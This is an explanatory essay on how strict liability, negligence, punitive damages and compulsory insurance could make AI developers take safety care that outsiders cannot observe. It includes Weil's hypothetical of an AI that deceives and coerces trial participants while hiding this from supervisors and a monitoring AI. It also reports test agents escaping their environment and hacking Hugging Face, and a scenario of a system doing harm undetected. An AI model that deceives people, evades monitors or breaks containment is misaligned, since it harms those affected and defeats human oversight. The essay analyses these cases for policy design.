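# Liability and insurance when AI developers' safety effort cannot be observed

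## Why shift risk onto AI developers instead of checking how careful they are?

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. Insurance lets whoever would have to pay transfer part of that risk to someone else for a premium. Lawyers and economists have begun to apply both to AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make most of their safety decisions in private. A government could inspect those decisions and judge whether they are adequate. It could instead make the company pay for whatever harm its systems cause and leave the choice of precautions to the people who know the systems best. Economists began working out the argument for this second approach in the 1970s, with drivers, polluters and power plants in mind.

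The underlying problem is moral hazard, the weakened incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss and cannot observe how much care is taken. Insurers popularized the term in the late nineteenth century to describe policyholders who became less careful once they were insured. An AI developer without insurance is in a similar position if its accidents harm third parties and it does not have to pay for the damage.

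Care here means the precautions a developer takes in training, testing, securing and deploying a system. Outsiders can check some of this care, for example by reading a published test report. They cannot check much of the rest, such as how long the testers had before launch or whether a manager acted on a worrying result. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) makes the same distinction for a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily verify that the utility has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators.

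Nobody has also settled what good care in AI development consists of. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that AI safety is a field "where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Even an inspector with full access would therefore have no agreed checklist. Weil concludes that developers are far better placed than regulators to weigh safety against innovation, and that they will use what they know if harm costs them money.

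### Paying for the result when effort is hidden

The standard model of hidden effort comes from Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). A principal hires an agent and cannot see how hard the agent works, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. Pay that rises with the result gives the agent a reason to work but also exposes the agent to luck. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average result, does not mind this exposure, so the principal can let the agent bear the whole result and need not monitor effort. Holmstrom set this case aside because it makes the problem too easy.

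Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes gives it a reason to take care even when nobody can observe its effort. This works as well as it does in the principal-agent model only if the developer is close to risk-neutral and has enough money to cover the whole harm. Holmstrom showed that adding an imperfect signal of effort to a contract based on the result alone improves it if, roughly, the signal carries some information about effort that the result does not. So a patchy audit can be worth having even where the developer already pays for harm.

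### One developer and one $10bn accident

Suppose a developer can spend $40m on extra care before releasing a model, which would cut the chance of the release causing $10bn of harm to outsiders from 2% to 1%. The expected harm, probability times size, would fall from $200m to $100m, so the $40m would be well spent.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. If $40m of testing would lower the chance of a $10bn harm by one percentage point, it would reduce the developer's expected payments by $100m. A developer that could afford to pay the $10bn would therefore do the testing. The court would have to determine whether the system caused the harm and how large the harm was, but it would not have to judge the quality of the testing.

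Under negligence, the ordinary rule in most accident cases, the developer pays only if the injured party proves that it failed to take reasonable care. If courts always judged this correctly, the careful developer would pay its $40m and nothing more, the careless one would expect to pay $200m, and the developer would again choose care. But the court must then measure the harm and also work out the optimal level of care and the level the defendant took (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). The legal standard cannot cover a precaution that the court cannot observe, so negligence gives the defendant no reason to choose it well.

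If injured parties can prove breach in one case in ten, a careless developer expects to pay $20m, a tenth of $200m, which is less than care would cost. The rule again gives developers a financial reason to take care once the chance of proof reaches one in five.

One in ten is only an illustration, and scholars disagree about how hard negligence would be to prove. According to Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many scholars think the opacity of AI decisions will ordinarily make negligence infeasible to prove. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think this obstacle is overrated. They argue that a court can ask whether the defendant's conduct was objectively reasonable, or whether the product's design was defective, without reconstructing what went on inside the model, and they apply this to self-driving cars and chatbots. Their argument deals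 well with the opacity of the model but less well with the opacity of the company, because the record of a decision to cut a month of testing is in the developer's own files.

### How much, as well as how carefully

Care is how a developer does its work, while activity level is how much work it does, meaning how many models it trains and how widely it deploys them. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives the two rules create to reduce accident losses. The rules affect activity level differently even when proof is not a problem.

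If a careful developer spends $40m on care for one more model, and the model imposes $100m of expected harm on other people, the full cost to society is $140m. Under negligence, the careful developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it will release the model even if it earns only $90m. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm as well, so it would not release the model. Courts could in principle judge activity levels under negligence too, but they would have to decide how many models a company ought to release, and they rarely attempt such judgments. Weil compares this to a road accident case, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. Weil expects that a negligence case would likewise not examine the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood system. This is a large part of Weil's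 case for strict liability, which would apply to AI through an existing doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities.

Strict liability has its own weakness, since developers are seldom the only people who affect the risk. Victims who can recover all their losses have less reason to be careful. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing, but this requires the court to judge the victim's care. Even with that defence, Shavell notes, no rule that depends only on the two sides' care gets both activity levels right. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. The developer's plainly does when a cyberattack that a model made possible hurts bystanders, but the answer is less obvious when people ignore warnings on a tool they chose to use.

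### Firms that could not pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and the unpaid part does not deter it. If the developer in the example has $3bn in assets, an accident costs it at most $3bn. Halving the chance of an accident then saves it an expected $30m, less than the $40m that care costs. In this example, strict liability fails to make care worthwhile for any firm with less than $4bn. It also fails to control activity level, because a careful firm with $3bn expects to pay only $30m towards $100m of expected harm, and so will release models that it should hold back.

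Shavell found that this problem weakens negligence less than strict liability, which is a difficulty for people who favour strict liability. Taking care frees a firm from liability entirely under negligence, but only lowers its odds of having to pay under strict liability. If a breach of negligence is certain to be discovered, a careless firm with $3bn in assets expects to lose 2% of them, or $60m, so it does better to spend $40m on care. The level of assets above which care is worthwhile falls from $4bn to $2bn.

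However, negligence has this advantage only if victims can often prove breach. The $3bn firm takes care under negligence only if they can do so in at least two cases out of three. More generally, with these numbers, negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does only when the chance of proof is above one half. Shavell's result is therefore of little help if a developer's care is almost impossible to observe.

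A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses the ranking for a different reason. Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. If care is money, a strictly liable firm that an accident would bankrupt pays for care partly with money it would have lost in the accident anyway, so it may take more care than it would under negligence. The effect is small when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the effective price of care by $0.4m, and the $3bn firm still declines to pay for it.

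The example's $3bn in assets may be low for this industry, since investors value the largest developers at many times the $10bn in harm. But market value depends on expected profits, and a catastrophe that the company caused would destroy much of that value before any court reached judgment. Victims could collect cash, insurance payouts and whatever the remaining business sold for. Shareholders could lose their whole investment, which is a real reason for care, but they could not lose more than that, however large the harm. Weil gives the case of a system that kills a million people. At $10m a life, the harm would be $10 trillion. Victims could probably collect $10bn from the largest developers, so the judgment-proof problem begins with larger accidents for those companies. For a start-up, it may begin at a small fraction of $10bn.

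### What an insurer changes

An uninsured firm with $5bn of assets takes care under strict liability, because care costs $40m and saves it $50m. If the firm buys a policy that covers the full $10bn at a flat premium of $200m, care still costs $40m but saves it nothing, so it stops taking care. The insurer expects this and charges for a 2% risk.

If the insurer can observe care, it can charge a careful firm $100m and a careless one $200m for the same policy. Care then saves the firm $100m, twice what it saved without insurance, because the premium reflects the whole $10bn while the firm's own exposure stopped at $5bn. This pricing would also restore care in the $3bn firm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise found that requiring cover tends to strengthen care where insurers can observe it and weaken it where they cannot. Shavell also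 noted a smaller problem, which is that paying the premium leaves a firm with less to lose.

| Rule and firm | Expected cost if careful | Expected cost if careless | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, able to pay | $140m | $200m | Yes |
| Negligence, able to pay, breach always proved | $40m | $200m | Yes |
| Negligence, able to pay, breach proved one time in ten | $40m | $20m | No |
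| Strict liability, $3bn of assets | $70m | $60m | No |
| Negligence, $3bn of assets, breach always proved | $40m | $60m | Yes |
| Strict liability, $5bn of assets, uninsured | $90m | $100m | Yes |
| Strict liability, $5bn of assets, full cover, flat premium | $240m | $200m | No |
| Strict liability, $5bn of assets, full cover, premium follows care | $140m | $200m | Yes |

An insurer that cannot observe a firm's care can still encourage it, though more crudely, by selling less than full cover. If the policy pays the first $6bn and leaves the remaining $4bn to the $5bn firm, care saves the firm $40m, just enough to cover its cost. Shavell expects a competitive market to produce this kind of partial cover. He did not think moral hazard justified government restrictions on liability insurance for firms that can pay for the harm they cause, although some countries were slow to allow liability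 insurance and the Soviet Union banned it.

Trout (2025) frames the practical question in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* as whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Those efforts include monitoring clients, pricing them individually and turning some away. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although it did not fund the research. The theory cannot settle whether insurers can assess an AI developer's care, which is an empirical question.

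A firm may also choose not to buy insurance. Without it, the $5bn firm expects to spend $90m, including the cost of care. With full cover and a premium that depends on its level of care, it would spend $140m. The extra $50m would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave victims to bear. Shavell showed that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no insurance, which is one reason to make cover compulsory.

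### Who ends up paying

Geistfeld, the Reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, objects that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off even if it makes AI safer. Many victims already have their own insurance, especially health insurance. When a company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, the public pays for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. Potential victims are worse off if this extra cost exceeds the value of the added safety.

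In the running example, moving from negligence with weak proof to strict liability cuts the combined cost of care and harm from $200m to $140m, but raises the expected compensation that passes through the developer's liability from $20m to $100m. The $60m gain disappears if each extra dollar of compensation costs more than 75 cents to deliver. Shavell cites estimates from 1985 to 2000 that put the legal and administrative cost at a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. At that rate, the objection holds. But those averages come from ordinary lawsuits, about half of them over car accidents in the United States, and they measure the cost of litigation rather than of duplicated insurance. A single $10bn claim would probably cost much less per dollar. The objection therefore looks strong for frequent, modest injuries that health insurers already cover, but much weaker for rare disasters.

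Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, also starts from health insurance but reaches the opposite conclusion. Consumers' health and disability insurers do not adjust their premiums for the AI products a customer uses, so when they bear the loss, the customer has no reason to avoid a dangerous product and the maker has no reason to improve it. Logue would therefore make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, through a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and administrative hearings instead of lawsuits. The proposal covers only physical harm. Logue would leave losses from AI financial advice to a heightened duty of care and fiduciary law, because those losses follow the market and hit everyone at once. Logue does not show that the safety gained exceeds the cost that Geistfeld worries about, and nobody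 seems to have measured either for AI.

It is also uncertain whether liability placed on a developer stays with the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then do their own safety work and compete for customers. In the basic version, only the firms lose money from accidents. The provider still invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

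Tsoy then makes the provider liable. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, fees rise to match, and safety investment and profits don't change. If the law creates new liability, everyone has a reason to do more safety work, because that work can reduce part of the new cost. The rest of the cost can't be reduced, so it lowers the profit on each sale, and a smaller business has less reason to invest. For example, a law that doubles the reducible part still raises investment unless the irreducible part takes more than half the margin.

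This warning is narrow. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that firms know how much the provider has invested, whereas liability is attractive precisely because care is hard to observe. Strict liability for harm to strangers would also be largely new liability, since strangers have no contract through which to bargain over safety. Where the provider passes liability on through its fees, buyers of a risky model pay more and use it less, which is the effect on activity level that negligence fails to produce. Weil similarly answers the charge that liability stifles innovation by arguing that it slows a release only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits.

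### Making proof easier

A middle course is to keep a test of fault or defect and help injured people meet it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, does this for defective products. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

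The claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show carelessness. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

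Even a modest change like this can matter if the developer can pay. In the example, care becomes worthwhile if the chance of a successful claim against a careless developer rises from one in ten to a little over one in five. For the $3bn firm, the chance would have to reach two in three. A developer whose product is free of defects still pays nothing for the risk that remains, so the activity level stays too high. Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. The directive would therefore not cover most of the losses from a $10bn accident that mainly affected businesses.

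## Can punitive damages make developers pay for catastrophes too large to compensate?

Easier proof does not help when an accident costs more than the developer could ever pay. Since early 2024, Weil has argued for charging developers in advance for uninsurable risk, Weil's term for the risk of harm so large that nobody could pay the award or no court could enforce it. After a near miss, a smaller and compensable harm that shows a catastrophe was possible, the developer would pay compensation for that harm and punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

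### Strict liability comes first

Victims of a near miss must win their case before a court can award punitive damages. Under negligence, they have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system does not count, as Weil (2024) notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Without an agreed standard of care, victims may be unable to name such a precaution. They have a better chance if the developer skipped a measure that its competitors treat as standard.

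In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that product liability is strict only for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its own specification. For AI, that would mean something like shipping the wrong copy of the model. Most victims would instead have to allege a defective design. The test is then whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is nearly the same as the test for negligence. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers, so it doesn't cover a system that a developer runs for its own purposes.

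Weil therefore turns to the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which makes people who blast rock or keep tigers pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. The doctrine covers unusual activities that foreseeably carry a serious danger of physical injury even when done with reasonable care. Weil argues that training and deploying systems with unpredictable capabilities qualifies. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reaches the same conclusion, citing AI creators' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do. Judges could adopt this view without new legislation, but Weil does not expect them to do so by default, because courts are unlikely to see any kind of software development as abnormally dangerous.

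Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would rather reform negligence law than adopt strict liability, because AI models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing and negligence takes more account of those benefits. Weil answers that grants and prizes reward such benefits more precisely than excusing developers from the harm they cause. To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, which would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime. This would help in the cases that matter most to Weil, where systems deceive people or steal from them. But the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care, and the doctrine would do little about the decision to build the system at all.

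### The clinical trial

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the most detailed version of Weil's main example. A company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue.

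Compensation comes to $10m. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2bn, so each participant receives $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation. Weil reasons that the system happened to reveal its bad behaviour over something small, perhaps because its goals were narrow or it understood little about its situation, but the people who deployed it could not have been confident that its failure would do so little harm.

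### A formula for the award

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), the punitive award to one plaintiff is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, as a reasonable person with the defendant's information would have estimated it at the time of training or deployment.
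- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut it by only a tenth, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10m each are worth $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss, N, is one-millionth of that, or $80bn. A plaintiff who suffered 1% of the compensable harm, from an injury half as closely tied to the extinction risk as the average, receives $80bn × 0.01 × 0.5, or $400m, in punitive damages.

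The $10m is roughly the figure US regulators use for a statistical life, but tort law allows less. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before death, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who lost it. If courts applied these rules literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of the argument would go that far, but still wants states to amend their wrongful death statutes.

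### Does the developer expect to pay N?

The formula is meant to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Whether it does depends on CT, which Weil uses in two ways. Weil defines it as the harm expected beforehand, but later in the same post describes estimating it as working out how much compensable harm the system "has actually done". The clinical trial uses the second meaning, since the hundred awards add up to exactly N.

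Suppose the release in the extinction example has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $500m of harm.

| | CT is the harm expected beforehand | CT is the harm actually done |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $50m | $500m |
| Total punitive awards after a near miss | $800bn | $80bn |
| Expected punitive payment at release | $80bn | $8bn |
| Expected payment if the developer halves the chance of a near miss but leaves N unchanged | $80bn | $4bn |

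The developer expects to pay N only on the first reading, where a developer that escapes payment nine times in ten must pay ten times N when it does pay. Polinsky and Shavell had already proposed this kind of scaling for wrongdoers who often escape being sued. The last row of the table bears on Weil's claim that a developer could not lower its expected punitive payment by reducing compensable harm alone, short of eliminating it. This is true only on the first reading, because on the second a developer can lower its expected payment by making near misses rarer, without making a catastrophe any less likely.

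The two readings give the same damages when some compensable harm is almost certain, so the clinical trial awards are correct if the system was bound to fail in that way. If the chance of that failure was one in ten, the awards should total $20bn, or $200m for each participant.

### Collecting the money

An $800bn award is useless if the developer cannot pay it. Weil told AXRP that liability policies usually cover at most about $10bn. If victims can collect only that much, a near miss costs the developer $500m in compensation and at most $9.5bn in punitive damages. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the expected punitive payment is $950m, little more than 1% of N. The developer would face the full charge only if the extinction risk from its release were below about one in 84 million.

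A limit on payment also changes what the developer gains from safety work. If the developer cuts the extinction risk to one in two million, the correct award falls from $800bn to $400bn, but the developer would pay $10bn either way, so it can save money only by preventing the near miss.

The largest developers could pay more than $10bn after a near miss, because it would leave most of their business intact, unlike a catastrophe. Weil assumed in the original paper that harms up to $1 trillion were insurable, and a developer with that much coverage could pay the whole $800bn. In the interview, Weil suggested that courts start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that shows it can buy a larger policy. A court may reduce a punitive award that would bankrupt the defendant, which would rule out the largest awards even if the developer could raise the money.

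Insurance would help, but many US states do not allow it for punitive damages. Finsness, in *Punitive damages*, counted 11 states around 2020 where such damages are clearly uninsurable, including California, New York and Florida, and four more that forbid cover for a defendant's own wrongdoing. In 2017 the insurer Chubb counted 20 or more states that forbid cover for directly assessed awards. Finsness works for Markel, an insurer whose Bermuda affiliate sells a companion policy that pays punitive damages where state law stops the main policy from doing so. The two policies share one limit per claim, so the companion policy does not increase the total available.

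The usual reason for banning insurance for punitive damages is that a defendant escapes punishment if an insurer pays. Baker, in *Reconsidering Insurance for Punitive Damages*, finds little evidence that courts need to intervene. The ban suits Weil's proposal especially poorly, because the proposed damages are meant to put a price on risk, and an insurer that charged riskier developers higher premiums would pass that price on to them. A statute creating near-miss damages would have to permit insurance for them.

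### Near misses that never come

The proposal works only if developers expect near misses. If they expect them strongly enough, they will take care, and no court will ever need to award punitive damages. Near misses may be rare, but Weil replies that a given system only needs to be likely to have one before it causes a catastrophe. A system might reveal itself because it has a narrow goal and no reason to avoid getting caught after achieving it, or because it attempts something ambitious and fails.

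Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, suggested a harder case, in which a very capable system either behaves well or does serious harm and gets away with it. Weil conceded that liability would then deter too little and other policies would be needed. Damages are also harder to collect when near misses are rare, because the awards must be larger. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the awards in the extinction example would have to total $8 trillion.

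Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil relies on the elasticity terms to prevent this, but they enter the formula as a ratio. If every near miss is equally loosely connected to the catastrophe, EP equals EA, the ratio is one, and the awards are as large as if the connection were tight. The ratio directs money towards the injuries most closely tied to the catastrophe, even if preventing them would do little to reduce the larger risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes a better argument, that the measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, are largely the ones that reduce catastrophic risk. This is plausible for accidents that begin with lax security, but less so for a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

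### Asking a jury for N

Weil would have expert witnesses estimate N from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the model is capable of taking it, and another to estimate the probability that it would take it if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm and adding up the results for all the routes gives a minimum, since the testers may have missed some routes.

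Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be improvised and highly variable, and to leave out much of the available information. Developers might then find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to the expected award. But this holds only for a developer that can pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $8bn, the developer can pay at most $10bn, and juries are equally likely to award $2bn or $14bn. The average award is correct, but the developer would pay either $2bn or $10bn, so it expects to pay only $6bn.

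Weil adds that every safety policy rests on an estimate of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of making its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This advantage is in tension with the definition of N, which depends on what the developer knew or should have known beforehand. The failure may show what the developer overlooked, but the jury must not treat the catastrophe as more likely simply because something went wrong.

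The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler rule, "foom liability", named after a supposed explosive growth in an AI system's abilities. A fixed formula would raise punitive damages with the number of items on a danger checklist that the incident met, leaving juries less discretion. Weil objects that the formula's weights are arbitrary and that many of the checklist items are matters of degree. But he would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the actual risk, and notes that a legislature could write one into law.

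### What the law would have to change

US states generally allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something close to it, and usually require clear and convincing evidence, so a careful developer would owe none even under strict liability. The Supreme Court has suggested that most punitive awards should be less than ten times the compensation, and that four times is close to the constitutional limit. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the $800bn award is 1,600 times. Courts have sometimes upheld high ratios, such as 45 to 1 against the retailer Target in South Carolina, but that award was only $4.5m. One of the Supreme Court's guideposts is the ratio of the award to the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff. Weil could rely on this, although a court would also have to count potential harm to people other than the plaintiff.

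Some states also cap punitive damages. Colorado limits them to the amount of compensation, according to Finsness, which would cut the $2bn in the clinical trial to $10m.

Trout objects that the proposal has no precedent, may violate the Constitution's due process clause and would require changes across all of tort law. Weil agrees with much of this, and told AXRP that courts are unlikely to abandon the malice requirement, since they ignored similar advice from Polinsky and Shavell. Weil looks to legislatures instead. A statute could limit the change to AI. It would also warn developers in advance, which removes one due process objection, but the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages might still be unconstitutional. Legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but Weil hopes that making developers pay for harm will look moderate if politicians begin to consider banning the most capable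 models.

Plaintiffs who receive $20m each for $100,000 of harm would also look undeserving to many voters. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers sending part of the money to an AI safety fund, which would leave the developer's incentive unchanged. Several states already take a share of punitive awards.

### The Hugging Face breach

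In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The breach is a good candidate for a near miss. Weil wrote a week later that it exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment, the same failures that the worst scenarios would involve.

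It would still fit the formula poorly. Punitive damages normally require a plaintiff with a loss to compensate, and the plaintiffs so far are a nonprofit and a state. The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September and wants the court to prevent a repetition (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued in November. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit meritless and says the state's suit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Hugging Face has not sued, and its chief executive has praised OpenAI's cooperation. If it did sue, its losses would be mainly the cost of repairing its systems, while the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities concerns physical harm.

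Fault might be easier to show here than Weil's general argument suggests. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. If a jury found this conduct reckless, ordinary punitive damages might be available without any reform. A California law in force since January also bars OpenAI from using the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

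The hard part would be setting N. It would be $80m if the jury put the chance of extinction from the test at one in a billion, and $80bn if the jury put it at one in a million. The public facts about the breach are not enough to tell which is closer. OpenAI could argue that the agents had a narrow aim, and Weil accepts that a developer justifiably confident of this would have risked much less.

### Tort law beside regulation

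The June 27 alert became public because OpenAI described it in its technical account of the breach. A developer that expected such records to increase its damages might investigate less and publish less. Ramakrishnan regards this as a basic defect of liability, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work in advance. Weil's formula partly addresses this problem by basing damages on what the developer should have known as well as what it knew. But a jury has trouble deciding what a test would have revealed if nobody ran it.

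Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had earlier described tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. They doubted that it could handle very large harms or keep pace with the technology. Weil replied that regulators must estimate the same risks earlier and with less information. Weil added that rules can enforce known safety practices but give companies little reason to look for better ones. Weil would accept regulation alongside liability, as long as complying with the rules did not protect a developer from lawsuits. Legislators could also settle the liability rules before the first case, which would answer the complaint that courts are slow.

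Weil concedes that liability does little about election interference, or about a developer whose published model helps foreign competitors and so pushes its rivals to take more risks. Weil adds that liability weakens if a government takes over the developers, or if another state's hackers steal a model that no private company could have protected. By 2026 Weil was writing that the most extreme risks call for "different tools", but still supported near-miss damages.

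Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung also worried about developers who underestimate the danger and go ahead anyway. The threat of damages will not restrain a company that is sure it will never have to pay them. Weil would require such a company to buy liability insurance before deploying a dangerous system, so that an insurer, which is more cautious and has its own money at stake, would have to agree first.

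## What would compulsory insurance add, and who would cover the largest losses?

A developer that could not pay for the harm from a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, since much of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear. Weil therefore expects developers not to insure against the largest catastrophes unless the law requires it.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a veto over deployment and add their capital to the developer's own. Taking care costs the $3bn firm in the running example $40m, and the table shows how much it would save the firm at different levels of required cover. The insurer pays first, and the firm then pays from its own assets.

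| Cover the law requires | Saving from care if the premium follows care | Saving from care if the premium is flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $30m |
| $2bn | $50m | $30m |
| $10bn | $100m | $0 |

Insurance cover of $2bn makes care worthwhile only if the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If both pay the same premium, $2bn of cover doesn't change a firm's incentive to prevent a $10bn accident, which would still bankrupt it, and full cover removes that incentive. A flat-premium $2bn policy would also weaken the firm's incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because the insurer would pay for a $1bn accident that the firm could have paid for itself. Weil wants policies that leave developers with part of the loss.

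In 2024 Weil proposed that the required amount of insurance should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil's July 2026 version looks more like ordinary business insurance, with one-year policies that cover the developer's whole operation. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model for anyone to run, or found capabilities beyond those already evaluated. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and Weil argues that neither task requires expert judgment about which models are safe. This is convincing for solvency but less so for the minimum, because if the minimum rises with capability, somebody has to measure capability. The government could avoid that only by using a cruder measure, such as computing power or revenue.

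### Insurers or hired auditors

Weil's July essay argues against a rival plan, under which the government would license private "independent verification organizations" to certify that developers meet its safety goals. Supporters say such verifiers would understand the technology better than an agency could. But developers would choose and pay them, as banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that approved bad securities before 2008. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but to spot them it would need the expertise it was relying on verifiers to provide. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it approves a dangerous developer.

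Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. An AI agent's cyberattack may hurt people who never dealt with the developer, so the developer's customers have less reason to demand honest tests.

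However, developers would also choose their insurers, and an insurer with little capital has less reason to be strict, because it would go bankrupt before paying the largest claims. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes even a financially sound insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For these, Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping some public oversight. The government would therefore still need some expertise of its own on the worst risks.

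Lawmakers have so far preferred auditors:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** This bipartisan bill reached the House on 23 July 2026 and would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to retain licensed verifiers. A month later one congressman was still pressing for a September committee session on the bill, and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported. By 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Weil thinks an amendment could add an insurance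 requirement.
- **California's SB 813.** The bill would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed in this year's session.
- **Connecticut's pilot.** A law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five verifiers for several years. Their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them.
- **The White House accord.** In early December the administration and AI companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

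Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement Weil objects to. No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Weil's precedents are insurance requirements for drivers, contractors and nuclear operators.

### Liability on the nuclear model

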